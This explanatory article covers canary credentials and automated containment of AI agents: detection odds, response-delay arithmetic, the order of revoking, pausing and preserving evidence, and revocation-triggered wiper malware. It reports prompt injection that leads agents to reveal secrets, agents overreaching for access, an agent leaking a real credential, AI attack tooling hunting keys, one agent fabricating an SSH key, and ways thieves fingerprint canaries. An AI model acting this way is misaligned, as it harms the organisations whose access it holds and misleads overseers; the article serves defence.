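# Automated incident response to canary credentials: revoking an AI agent's access, alerting security staff and quarantining its sessions

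## What is a canary credential, and what does a hit prove?

A canary credential is a fake key, token or password that a defender plants so that any attempt to use it raises an alert. Security staff also call it a honeytoken. A hit is one recorded attempt to use the credential. No legitimate program has reason to do so, so a hit suggests a break-in or a misbehaving program. The technique is older than language models. In *PHANTOM*, Weinberg (2026) credits the formal concept to the researcher Spitzner, whose categories also included fake user accounts, files and database records.

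In automated incident response, software responds to the alert by cutting off the suspect's access, notifying security staff and isolating the suspect, in some designs before a person has reviewed the alert. The suspect may be an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example by running commands or calling other companies' services. A session is one continuous run of an agent, with its own context (the text the model works from), processes, connections and temporary credentials. Other systems authorise the agent's requests under an agent identity, which is an account or a role. Several sessions can share one identity, in which case cutting off that identity stops them all.

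Agents carry several kinds of credentials, which differ mainly in how long they last. A long-lived key, such as an access key for Amazon's cloud platform AWS, works until someone disables it. When a program asks to act under a role, the cloud platform issues temporary role credentials, which usually expire within hours. Many other services issue an access token and a refresh token. The program sends the access token with each request and, when the access token expires, uses the refresh token to get another. The credential lifetime is the time from a credential's issue to its automatic expiry, and renewal is obtaining a new temporary credential.

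Revocation disables a credential before it expires. Quarantine isolates a session so that it can do nothing further, and preserves it for investigators to study. Together, the two are called containment, and the response delay is the time from the hit until containment takes effect. The blast radius is everything an intruder can read, change or use with the access they have gained.

### One hit on an AWS canary

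An AWS canary has to be a genuine key, because AWS would reject an invented one and the defender would learn nothing. The defender, or a company that offers canaries as a service, creates a working key in a monitored AWS account and attaches a policy that denies every action.

In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes an attacker stealing and trying to use AWS canaries. Honeypots, which are machines that exist only to attract attackers, served the canaries in .env files, the plain-text files in which developers keep settings and secrets. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo posing as the web crawlers of well-known AI companies took seventeen sets of credentials. Ten seconds after the credentials were issued, the same machine made nineteen calls to Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models. Each call requested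 the cheapest generative model, and AWS refused them all.

On 3 September, a second operator, using different addresses from the thieves', tried canaries in bursts at thirty-four calls per second, mostly to check email and text-message quotas. It started with an identity check, GetCallerIdentity, which returns the account and role that a key belongs to. This was the only call in each burst that succeeded, and it is enough to count as a hit. Thieves use it to test whether a key is live because it changes nothing and AWS answers it even when a policy denies everything else.

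AWS logs each call in CloudTrail. The entry records the time, the credential, the source address, the name the calling program gives for itself, the action and any refusal. Monitoring software looks for entries that involve the canary and sends the alert, which in this case came from the canary company Tracebit. One alert exposed a theft by a machine in Brussels, which tried a canary ten seconds after taking it, but hrbrmstr found no trace of that machine in the honeypots' own logs.

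The post also argues that such fast use triggers the alert before the attacker has finished. That depends on the speed of the alerting system as well as the thief's. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, writes in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* that AWS alerts from the free Canarytokens service are delayed by 2 to 30 minutes because they pass through CloudTrail first.

### What the alert can name

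If a defender copies one canary into ten repositories, a hit shows only that at least one of them has leaked. If each repository has a different canary and the defender records which went where, the defender can tell which repository leaked. Software can do the same for sessions by creating a new canary at the start of each run and recording which session received it. A hit still doesn't identify the thief, because the address it came from may belong to a rented server or, as with the second operator above, to someone other than the person who took the key.

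The name's value as evidence depends on where the canary was placed. Zeltser suggests a fake backup profile inside the real AWS credentials file, a decoy copy of an infrastructure configuration file, or an unused environment variable, which is a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The newsletter tl;dr sec lists a free tool by Tracebit's Alessandro Brucato that plants AWS canaries in the automated pipelines that build and test software. A hit on a canary in a file points to something that opened the file. A hit on an environment variable narrows the search less, because every program that the agent starts normally inherits the variable, including a malicious software package that the model never examined.

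Defenders can also place canaries in an agent's tool settings. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services, and list their MCP servers in a settings file. In *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, Zeltser adds a fake server called "vault" to that list. The server sends one alert when a visitor asks which tools it offers and another when the visitor calls a tool, and the second alert includes the visitor's request. The server can also hand out an AWS canary, so that a later login attempt raises another alert. But the defender's own agent loads the same settings file and will connect to the fake server in every session unless the defender disables the entry.

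A model reads any canary placed in its context, so the reading itself proves nothing. Chauhan and Revankar (2026) studied this arrangement in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*. Agents often hold API keys, database passwords and other secrets in the same context as web pages and emails, and a hostile page can contain instructions that lead the agent to reveal them. The prototype kept the real credentials in a separate store for the tools and put only canaries in the model's context. Its alarm went off when a canary appeared in the model's output, before anyone had tried to log in with it.

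The paper gives a simple formula for a deployment in which real credentials are visible too. Suppose the context holds m real credentials and k canaries, the attacker takes one at random, and the detector misses a leaked canary with probability β. The chance of detection is then

k / (m + k) × (1 − β).

With two real credentials, six canaries and a miss rate of 1%, the chance of detecting an attacker who picks one credential at random is 0.75 × 0.99, or about 74%. This result depends mostly on the choice being random. If the text around a key shows which one the database tool uses, the attacker takes that one and the first factor falls towards zero.

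Canaries did much worse than 74% in the experiments. Chauhan and Revankar compared them with filters on incoming text, a probe that checks the model's internal activations for signs of credential access before it produces any output, and a score that adds up suspected leakage over a whole conversation.

| Test | Method | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn attacks | Canaries alone | 30% | 0% |
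| Single-turn attacks | Input filter alone | 60% | 15% |
| Single-turn attacks | Canaries and input filter | 82% | 15% |
| Single-turn attacks | Activation probe alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Single-turn attacks | Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% |
| Slow leaks over 20 turns | Canaries alone | 6% | 0% |
| Slow leaks over 20 turns | Cumulative score | 90% | 0% |

In a separate small test, the detector recognised 99% of single canaries leaked intact. Detection is harder when an attacker has the model encode the secret or release it a few characters at a time, because no intact canary then appears in the output. The slow-leak figures rest on only 50 synthetic conversations, and the probe needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not provide. The prototype also did not check the structured arguments that an agent passes to its tools, which Chauhan and Revankar call a severe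 blind spot because agents mostly use credentials there. A live AWS key planted in the context covers part of the gap. A thief who disguised the key to get it out must restore it before AWS will accept it, and AWS logs the attempt.

### Six possible causes

A hit shows that someone or something had the canary credential and tried to use it. This can happen for different reasons, and how much containing the agent would help depends on the reason.

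| Cause | What happened | Effect of revoking the agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| Outside thief | An intruder copied the canary from a machine, repository or log | None on the canary; useful if the thief also took the agent's real credentials |
| Injected instructions | Hostile text in a page, email or tool result directed the agent to the canary | Stops this agent, but the text remains for the next one to read |
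| Overreach | The agent went looking for more access than its task required | Stops the agent |
| Honest mistake | The agent picked the wrong profile or connected to everything in its settings | Stops harmless work |
| Curious employee or scanner | A person or an indexing program tried what it found | None |
| Leak at a supplier | A company that processes the agent's prompts lost or misused them | None on whoever holds the copy |

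In the classic case, an outside thief uses the canary, and the software company Grafana Labs learned of an intrusion this way. The first clue to who used a canary is the source address of the request. A request from the session's own machine suggests that the agent or something running beside it used the canary, while a request from an unrelated network means that the canary has left that machine.

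The three causes in which the agent itself makes the request are much harder to tell apart. Tracebit argues that a canary works without any diagnosis of whether hostile text steered the agent or the agent merely had too much permission. That is right for detection, but the response still has to differ, because an injected agent, unlike a mistaken one, leaves hostile text behind for others. Tracebit also expects a customer's approved coding agents to trip canaries eventually, treats those alerts as noise, and tags each alert to show whether an approved agent caused it. The tag doesn't show that the alert is harmless, because an approved agent that obeys a hostile web page gets the same tag.

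Some types of canary get more innocent hits than others. Zeltser ranks web addresses as the noisiest, because people click on links, and build systems and document indexers fetch any address they find. Trying an AWS key is more deliberate, but some scanners do it to check whether an exposed key is live, so even a key hit can be innocent.

### The Dragos experiment

Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos tested for leaks at inference providers, companies that run AI models on behalf of others. According to Constantin's *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026), Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own web links and working credentials, including AWS keys for empty accounts. As Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of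 Prompt Theft* points out, each secret appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it proved that someone had read that prompt.

Dragos found attackers taking data from three hosting providers. The earliest breach had been going on since mid-July, and none of the three providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred planted AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and attempted to add users of their own. Tens of thousands of calls to AWS used the planted keys. Constantin reports that on 1 November the same attacker started using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for probing systems for weaknesses.

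Other planted secrets leaked without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), by the anoni.net community, describes a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest reseller. Any seller could turn on logging and keep customers' prompts. Some tried to log in to Dragos's test servers, apparently from home internet connections. The systems of one Chinese AI laboratory opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those that Dragos had marked as not to be stored or collected.

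A login with a planted AWS key from an unknown network is strong evidence that someone copied the prompt and searched it for secrets, while an opened link proves only that a system processed the text. For example, the Chinese AI company MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and automatically opened some of them. It also said that it had found no sign of prompts or responses reaching third parties in the requests it checked. This monitoring is an example of the scanner in the table above, run by a supplier the customer may never have chosen.

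A unique canary identifies the leaked prompt but not the company that leaked it. Requests often pass through several companies on the way to the model, and each of them can see the whole text. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that some prompts for US providers reached Chinese AI organisations, and that one planted link turned up in an internal company chat in China. Investigators therefore have to trace the prompt's route. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes what this involved for the company, which passes customers' requests on to many providers. OpenRouter removed three providers, withdrew the no-retention label from 125 model endpoints, notified the customers it thought were affected, and began checking where providers forward requests. It is also adapting the canary method for continuous testing.

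If a working agent had sent the planted prompts, revoking its access after the hit would not have stopped the thief, who already had a copy of them. The agent would only have been sending its context to the model, as it must on every step. Revoking any real credentials in the same prompts would help, however. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' requests, which the providers were processing alongside the bait. Atlas Cloud, a reseller of MiniMax models, therefore told customers to treat every secret sent to the affected models as exposed and to revoke whatever had leaked.

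A canary can leave a developer's disk by the same route. HD Moore, who led the Dragos research, warns in Cybernews that agents will send whatever they can read, including credentials. If an agent opens a file containing a canary, perhaps while searching a project for something else, the canary enters its context and is sent to the provider. Security staff could trace a hit weeks later to that file, even though the theft happened at another company.

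An incident at Together AI, another inference provider, involved two of the causes. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's coding agents put a real credential in a public code repository. An intruder used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts, which included five decoy credentials from security researchers. The agent's mistake at Together AI was, for its customers, a leak at a supplier.

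### Why silence proves little

A thief who recognises a canary can avoid using it. Zeltser notes that researchers have catalogued the fingerprints of canaries from the free Canarytokens service, and advises running one's own service where the stakes are high. One fingerprint is the account number encoded in an AWS key's identifier, which a thief can check against a list of known canary accounts without contacting AWS. Other signs appear only after the thief tries the key. In the thefts that hrbrmstr recorded, AWS's error messages included a policy name ending in "DenyAll", which strongly hinted at a canary, but the attempt had already triggered the alert.

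Weinberg tried to measure how much a better disguise helps. The study generated 32 canaries from generic templates and 32 that used an organisation's own domain, service names and naming habits, and tested both sets on three simulated scanners. The scanners flagged 39% of the template canaries and 13% of the tailored ones. Tailoring plausibly helps, but the test favours the tailored set because one scanner checks for generic phrases that the generator avoids, and another gives better scores for the organisation-specific terms that it inserts. The reported rise in "human acceptance" from 6% to 100% comes from a scoring formula, with no human judges. The generator also puts 17 characters after the standard prefix of an AWS key, where Amazon puts 16, so a thief could identify its AWS canaries by their length.

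Evidence from agents acting as attackers suggests the opposite. The canary company Thinkst reports in *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) that a range of open and commercial models fell for its decoy every time on its internal test networks. That decoy is a verbose web service rather than a key. It also prompts visiting agents to identify themselves, with mixed results. One agent supplied an SSH key that did not exist.

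Some thieves never use a stolen canary credential. Someone who copies prompts to get the source code or business plans in them doesn't need to log in anywhere. A buyer of stolen data may also wait before using a credential. Cybernews mentions planted links that someone opened months after a single request. Dragos could count only thefts in which someone eventually used a planted secret, so its count of three breached providers is a minimum.

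## How quickly must the response act?

When a thief or a misbehaving agent does use a canary, containment limits the damage only if it takes effect soon enough. Suppose a thief copies a canary along with some real credentials. Let h be the time from the theft to the hit, R the response delay, and d the time from the theft to the event that the defender most wants to prevent, such as the first download of customer data. Containment arrives in time if

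h + R < d.

The defender can shorten R by design but has little influence over h and d. The defender has more time if a thief tests every key before using any of them, because h is then small. But a thief who goes straight to the real credentials may reach d before touching the canary, in which case even an instant response is too late.

### The four parts of the response delay

- **Alerting** runs from the hit until the alert reaches the person or program that will act on it.
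- **Decision** runs from the alert until that person or program orders containment.
- **Revocation calls** are the requests to each service to disable the agent's credentials. This part ends when the last service confirms.
- **Enforcement** runs from that confirmation until every server refuses the credentials, because a cloud platform needs time to spread a permission change across its machines.

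The table below uses assumed figures to compare an AWS canary, whose alert depends on Amazon's logs, with a canary that leads to the defender's own server. It leaves out the time needed to isolate the session, since isolation can happen in parallel.

| Part | AWS canary, person decides | AWS canary, software decides | Own-server canary, person decides | Own-server canary, software decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
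| Alerting | 300 s | 300 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Decision | 600 s | 1 s | 600 s | 1 s |
| Revocation calls | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Enforcement | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Response delay | 15 min 35 s | 5 min 36 s | 10 min 40 s | 41 s |

Automating the decision saves about ten minutes with either canary. With the AWS canary, the response still takes more than five and a half minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the log. The delay falls under a minute only when a fast canary is paired with an automatic decision, and enforcement then takes up the largest part of it.

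Ten minutes is also an optimistic estimate for a human response, since it assumes that someone is on duty and believes the alert. KrebsOnSecurity's *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (2026) describes a much slower response at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A contractor had left dozens of the agency's credentials, including administrator keys for AWS servers, in a public code repository for almost six months. CISA quickly acknowledged the warning it received on 15 May 2026 but took more than 48 hours to invalidate the AWS keys. It blamed the complexity of its systems and their connections to outside partners, and its incident playbook did not cover GitHub or cloud services. No canary was involved, since the credentials were real and the warning came from outsiders. But the delay came after the warning, so a faster alert would not have shortened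 it.

### Why some canaries alert sooner than others

An AWS canary depends on CloudTrail for its alert. CloudTrail delivers records in batches, typically 5 to 15 minutes after a call but with no guarantee, according to Amazon documentation cited in CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), a study of stolen AWS keys. The defender's own log software adds further delay. Zeltser gives a wider range, 2 to 30 minutes, for the free Canarytokens service. If the log takes 15 minutes to arrive instead of 5, the automatic response in the table takes as long as the one in which a person decides.

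The study's timeline fits poorly with those figures. In the first theft, someone used the canary between 18:58:00 and 18:58:19, and the alert went out at 18:58:20. A second call, made in the following minute, produced an alert at 18:59:58. The call times are only ranges, so the delays are approximate, but they suggest that some AWS canaries alert within a minute. A defender can measure a canary's delay by using it several times and timing the alerts.

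Other canaries can raise an alert as soon as a request arrives, because they lead the visitor to a machine that the defender runs and do not depend on a cloud provider's log. They include fake web addresses, Zeltser's decoy MCP server and Thinkst's decoy web service. The speed does not make these alerts more reliable, and web addresses are a poor trigger for automatic containment because they are the noisiest canaries. A call to a tool on the decoy MCP server is a better trigger, because it also raises an immediate alert and is more deliberate than merely connecting to the server.

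*Honeypots for AI Agents* describes a third arrangement, in which a tool called Snare plants a fake AWS profile with a hook, a small command that runs when a program on that machine looks up the fake credentials. The hook sends an alert before the program has sent anything to Amazon, so the alert doesn't depend on CloudTrail's logs arriving. The post gives no timings. This design suits an agent that misbehaves on the machine where Snare is installed, but a thief who copies a key and tries it elsewhere never runs the hook. A defender worried about both also needs a key that Amazon will log.

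### How soon thieves try a stolen key

CyberDesserts measured h directly by timing the gap between when a canary was first read and when it was first used at AWS. For five days in May 2026, it ran a server that looked like exposed AI infrastructure, with AWS canaries in files such as .env. In six cases the gap was between about 30 and 105 seconds. A seventh thief took 37 minutes, probably because the stolen keys were queued for later testing. The Tokyo machine that hrbrmstr recorded took only ten seconds.

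The thefts were clearly automated. In the first, one machine tried 1,139 file paths in 19 seconds. Less than 50 seconds after the theft, a different machine running different software used the canary. One operator could have controlled both machines, so blocking the address that read the file would not have stopped the second machine from testing the canary.

The six cases are a small sample, and they are not fully independent because three of the canaries ended up with the same group of rented machines, which probably had one operator. The range also covers only thieves who tested a key. About 22% of operators who looked for AWS's standard credentials file went on to test a key.

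CyberDesserts concludes that the time between exposure and use is too short for defenders to react. That is a sound warning about real keys, but testing a canary key triggers the response. If a thief tests the canary within a minute, the response starts then, and the outcome depends on how long the thief takes to do damage.

One of the six thieves gives some idea of that. After checking the canary's identity, the operator spent about six minutes finding out what else the key could do:

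| Time after first use | Service tried |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Identity check |
| 60 s | File storage |
| 3 to 4 min | Sending email |
| 5 to 6 min | Sending notifications |

If the thief had surveyed a real key's access on the same schedule, a response delay of 41 seconds would have cut off access before the storage check. A delay of 5 minutes 36 seconds would have let the thief almost complete the survey, and a delay of 15 minutes 35 seconds would have left the thief more than nine minutes to exploit whatever the survey had found.

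### The ARTEX intrusions

ARTEX, the tool that one of the Dragos attackers used, is a free framework for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Its developer put it on GitHub in July 2026 and withdrew it in October after criminals and state-backed groups began using it, but copies still circulate. The operator states a goal in plain language. A planning agent breaks the goal into short tasks, worker agents carry them out with ordinary hacking tools, and each result they record prompts the planner to continue. According to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, Microsoft found no new attack techniques in it. Attackers work faster with it because no person has to read one result before the next step starts. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that used it to speed up work they were already doing.

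In the fastest published case, an AI agent was pulling data from a victim's Azure Key Vault, where Microsoft's cloud customers store passwords and keys, five minutes after it began searching public GitHub repositories. The agent had found a secret that an application used to log in, and used it to sign in to the victim's Microsoft cloud as that application. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes the attackers' use of ARTEX to search for such secrets, and Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) recounts the sequence.

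Help Net Security attributes this intrusion to ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360 says Microsoft tied the five-minute case only to agentic software in general. The timing is not in dispute, but Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that it describes one observed case, not an average.

The five minutes include the search, so the time from sign-in to theft was shorter. If the agent had found a canary beside the real secret and tried the canary first, only the 41-second response in the table would have had a good chance of stopping the download.

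Some of the agent's Key Vault requests failed because they used the wrong version of Microsoft's programming interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the right version and the same secrets. A refused request may therefore delay an agent for less than a minute. If containment disables one credential but leaves another working, the agent can find the second in the time it takes to read an error message and retry.

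The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. This is longer than the five-minute case, but it can include the time taken to break in, whereas the agent in that case found a working secret. The FBI warns that ARTEX's noisy traffic may well set off alerts but that its speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* notes that the FBI overview summarises eleven earlier reports and contains no new incidents.

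The FBI also lists actions that could serve as deadlines. ARTEX agents took less than a second per check to test what stolen Azure credentials allowed, and they added their own credentials to existing applications. Once an intruder has added a credential, revoking the stolen one no longer ends the intrusion. A defender may therefore care more about acting before the intruder adds a credential than before the first download.

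The newsletter Resilient Cyber (2026) quotes the security company CrowdStrike for a record "breakout time" of 27 seconds, the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. No response in the table would beat that, but 27 seconds was the fastest case in a year, and a slower response may still stop most other intruders.

### Intrusions that left more time

An automated attack can spend hours on discovery and only minutes on destruction. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker, which Microsoft calls Storm-3168, who controlled two application accounts in a victim's cloud. The attacker used one to make more than 300 successful discovery requests over about 15.5 hours, and the other to make more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes. Most of the targeted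 storage accounts were lost.

If the attacker had tried a canary early in the 15.5 hours, even a slow human team would have had time to act. If the attacker had first tried one when the deletions began, each minute of response delay would have allowed at least 14 more deletion attempts, assuming an even pace. A response that took 41 seconds would have allowed roughly 10 attempts, and one that took 5 minutes 36 seconds roughly 80. A person deciding on an AWS alert would have responded after the last attempt. Placing canaries where an intruder looks first can therefore gain more time than any improvement in the response. The attacker failed to delete the victim's SQL databases because of an unsupported interface version, much the same error that the agent in the five-minute case corrected in 28 seconds.

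An ARTEX case at the security company Barracuda was even slower. According to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, the intrusion began with an unused cloud key and spread to about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it. The problem was late detection, and a response 15 minutes after an early canary hit would have been fast enough.

### What the measurements leave out

The five-minute case, the CrowdStrike record and the FBI's "under three hours" all describe fast attacks. Fast attacks attract more attention than slow ones, and many of the organisations that publish them sell defences. None of the three figures shows what share of intrusions a response within one minute, or within ten, would have stopped.

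No case here measures both d and h for the same attacker, and a defender needs both to know how much delay is acceptable. The Microsoft reports give some information about d because the attackers used real credentials, but nobody knows when, or whether, those attackers would have tried a canary. CyberDesserts measured h by using canaries, but its thieves had no real credentials to exploit.

An agent can find credentials without using them, as a test by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, shows. Help Net Security reports that GitGuardian's researchers gave an ARTEX agent a simulated repository containing nine credentials. The agent began looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions did not mention them. In every run in which it investigated, it found eight of the nine, including an AWS key that a developer had deleted in the next change,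 but it declined to use them. If the nine had been canaries that alert only on use, none would have triggered an alert.

Criminal operators seem to test the credentials they steal. In the campaign that Cybernews describes, Amazon's decoy systems captured the working notes of ARTEX agents that had spent about a month stealing keys for AI services. The agents checked that each key worked before adding it to a shared pool, and in one campaign they graded every credential by what it gave access to. Such testing would set off a canary, but not necessarily at once. The attackers in the Dragos experiment took hours to try some of the planted AWS keys, which would have given them time to use any real credential in the same prompts first.

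## In what order should the response act?

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) is the current edition of SP 800-61, a guide from the US standards agency NIST. It describes containment as preventing an incident from expanding. It suggests that organisations consider automating some containment, for example by moving a compromised machine to an isolated network or halting an infected container, and that staff should still be able to choose actions manually. It does not set an order for response actions. NIST left detailed procedures out of this edition because they change too often and vary too much between organisations.

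A defender can build the response to a canary hit from seven steps, with the third and fourth starting together:

1. Authenticate the alert. The software checks the sender's signature and looks up the canary in the defender's records. If either check fails, it pages a person and contains nothing, because otherwise anyone who could forge an alert could shut down the agents.
2. Map the canary to a session, an agent identity and a machine. The software needs a record of where each canary went and a list of the credentials each session holds.
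3. Contain the session. The software needs an administrative account of its own, which the agent cannot alter. If a call fails, it retries for a few seconds and then does something broader, such as disabling the whole agent identity.
4. Page security staff. The page needs only the alert and whatever step 2 found. If nobody acknowledges it, the software pages the next person on the list.
5. Preserve evidence. The software copies the session's memory, context and files to storage that the agent cannot write to. If the copy fails, the session stays in quarantine and nobody deletes it.
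6. Verify that access has stopped. The software tries a harmless action that the agent's role used to allow, expects a refusal, and searches the logs for later successes. If the agent still has access, the software returns to step 3 and contains more.
7. Widen or release. Staff need the results of steps 5 and 6 to decide whether to contain other sessions or restore this one. Until they decide, the session stays in quarantine.

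The identity check GetCallerIdentity cannot be used to verify containment, because it succeeds even when the agent's access is denied. CloudTrail's records also arrive late, so an empty log one minute after containment does not prove that the denial worked.

Repeated alerts are normal because thieves may try canaries in rapid bursts, as in hrbrmstr's honeypots. A response that started afresh for each call would flood staff with pages, so the software should group alerts by canary and session. Each action should also be safe to repeat. Attaching the same deny policy twice does no harm, but a second snapshot must not overwrite the first. A later hit from a new address still needs its own review, because it may mean someone else has a copy of the canary.

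If the record identifies only an agent and not a session, the software can stop every session under that agent's identity, though this will also interrupt some harmless work. If the record identifies only a repository, there may be no agent to contain, and the urgent task is to revoke any real credentials stored beside the canary. Some services now allow more selective revocation. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announced that administrators can revoke a single type of credential for one user, whereas the earlier emergency control disabled all of that user's credentials at once.

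The hardest choice is whether to preserve evidence before or after containment.

### Copying the evidence first

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* puts the evidence first. The guidance is for agents that behave abnormally, but a canary hit could start the same sequence:

1. Copy the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations to Amazon's storage service, S3.
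2. Attach a policy that denies every action to the agent's role. The role itself remains, so that investigators can examine it.
3. Broadcast a quarantine event. Workflows that depend on the agent then stop calling it and switch to a safe fallback.

AWS also recommends that more than one person approve an agent's restoration, and that defenders test the whole procedure every quarter.

Copying comes first because evidence can disappear. An agent's memory may hold the only copy of the hostile text that misdirected it, or of a command it was about to run. Revocation can erase that memory indirectly, because an agent whose requests suddenly fail may exit, and the platform may then delete its container. The agent may instead keep running, fill its context with error messages and look for other credentials.

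However, access continues during the copying. If a snapshot takes 90 seconds, an assumed but plausible figure, the fastest response in the earlier comparison would take 131 seconds instead of 41. AWS promises isolation "within minutes", which is fast enough for many intruders but not the quickest.

In *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, Brezinski and Killalea (2002) tell investigators to "remove external avenues for change" before they collect any evidence. Investigators should then copy what disappears soonest, such as memory before disk, and should not shut the machine down until they have finished. The guidelines also warn against trusting programs on the suspect machine. For an agent, that means taking the snapshot from the host system rather than asking the agent to report its own state.

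### Pausing or isolating the session first

Pausing a process stops it from running but leaves its memory intact. Software can then revoke the agent's credentials while the agent can't react, and copy the memory afterwards. Cutting the network alone also stops the agent from reaching other services, but the agent can still change or delete files on its own machine.

The table below compares the orders, timed from the moment the software decides to act. It assumes 2 seconds to pause a session, 3 to cut its network, 90 to copy the evidence, and 35 to revoke the credentials and have the cloud platform enforce the change.

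| Order | Agent keeps online access for | Thief with copied credentials keeps access for | Risk to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, revoke | 125 s | 125 s | The agent changes its state during copying |
| Revoke, copy | 35 s | 35 s | The agent may exit or delete files before the copy is complete |
| Cut network, revoke, copy | 3 s | 38 s | The agent can still alter local files |
| Pause, revoke, copy | 2 s | 37 s | Low, if the paused session survives until the copy is complete |

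At the pace of the Storm-3168 deletions, an outside intruder could make about 30 attempts while the software followed AWS's sequence, and 8 or 9 under any of the other sequences. Pausing first takes two seconds longer than revoking immediately, but it removes most of the reason to copy first.

Pausing an agent does not cancel a job that a cloud service has already accepted, and it does not affect a helper agent on another machine or a thief with copied credentials. AWS considers it a mistake to stop an agent without revoking its credentials, because someone can restart it with the same identity and permissions. The software must also pause containers rather than stop them, because stopping a container usually discards its memory and pausing preserves it. The defender may not be able to pause an agent that runs on a developer's laptop or one that a supplier runs.

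### Malware that waits for revocation

In most incidents, the main objection to revoking access first is that evidence may be lost. The Mini Shai-Hulud campaign of May 2026 showed a more serious risk, because its malware could destroy the victim's files when access was revoked.

The campaign spread through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On 11 May, attackers hijacked the automated release process of TanStack, a popular set of web-development tools, and published 84 malicious package versions in six minutes. The malware stole credentials from machines that installed the packages and used those credentials to infect more packages. By the end of the day, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages.

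Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) describes malware that installed a background service called gh-token-monitor, which used the stolen token to send a request to GitHub every 60 seconds. If GitHub answered with an error code beginning with 40, as it does for a revoked token, the service deleted the user's home directory. According to Unit 42, the service shut itself down after 24 hours.

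A responder who revokes first has very little time to recover from the mistake. Suppose GitHub starts refusing the token at a random point in the 60-second cycle, and the responder cuts the machine's network T seconds later. For T up to 60, the chance that the deletion has already started is

T / 60.

The chance that the deletion has begun is about 8% after a gap of 5 seconds and 50% after 30 seconds, and it is practically certain to have begun after a minute.

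An AI agent that installs packages can bring this malware onto its machine, where the malware may trip a canary. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* examines the source code of a successor that appeared in June. One module, which spreads through AWS, tests the machine's default AWS credentials with GetCallerIdentity. If those credentials were a canary, the test would trigger an alert from the agent's machine. An automatic response might attribute the alert to the agent and revoke everything it held, including the GitHub token that the malware was checking.

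Not every infected machine has the trap. The Miasma code installs it only when the malware has to use the victim's own token to send out stolen data and the victim doesn't belong to an enterprise-managed GitHub organisation. Many company agents would therefore be unaffected. However, Miasma's version runs for 72 hours, three times as long as the May version, and also targets the Documents folder by name.

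The trap appeared again in August, in a worm that spread through the npm packages keyv and cacheable. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) found that this version ran whatever command the attacker had supplied, so researchers could not know in advance whether revocation would delete files, reinfect the machine or do nothing. The worm also planted startup instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so opening an infected project folder could be enough to run the worm. Investigators should therefore open copies of infected projects only in an isolated environment, and should not ask a coding agent on their own machine to inspect them.

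### What responders advised

Responders agreed that revocation should not come first, but they differed on what should.

| Source | Recommended order |
|---|---|
| Snyk | Disable the monitoring service, remove the malware's other startup hooks, replace credentials |
| Semgrep | Kill the monitoring service, replace credentials |
| Rapid7 | Isolate affected systems, revoke tokens |
| Infinum | Isolate the machine, make a forensic copy, replace credentials |
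| Marinho, for the August worm | Isolate the machine, preserve evidence, remove the malware, replace credentials |

Snyk and Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) recommend disabling the service, which works if the responder knows what to look for. Software reacting to a canary hit usually cannot determine which malware is present, or whether there is any. Isolation, which Rapid7 puts first, does not require identifying the malware.

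Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes the software company's response to malware that could wipe a machine when a token was revoked. Infinum first told all its engineers not to revoke tokens or kill processes on their machines, since one well-meaning person could have set off the deletion. It then used its device-management system to search every machine for traces of the malware. It found no infected machines, so it never tried the rest of its plan. The account supports warning staff early, but it doesn't show whether isolating, copying and then revoking would have saved an infected machine.

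Delaying revocation is also risky because the thief's copy of the token keeps working. The August worm used stolen npm tokens to publish more infected packages, which is why Marinho would replace those tokens first once the machine was clean. NIST similarly warns that while a team delays containment to watch an attacker, the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems.

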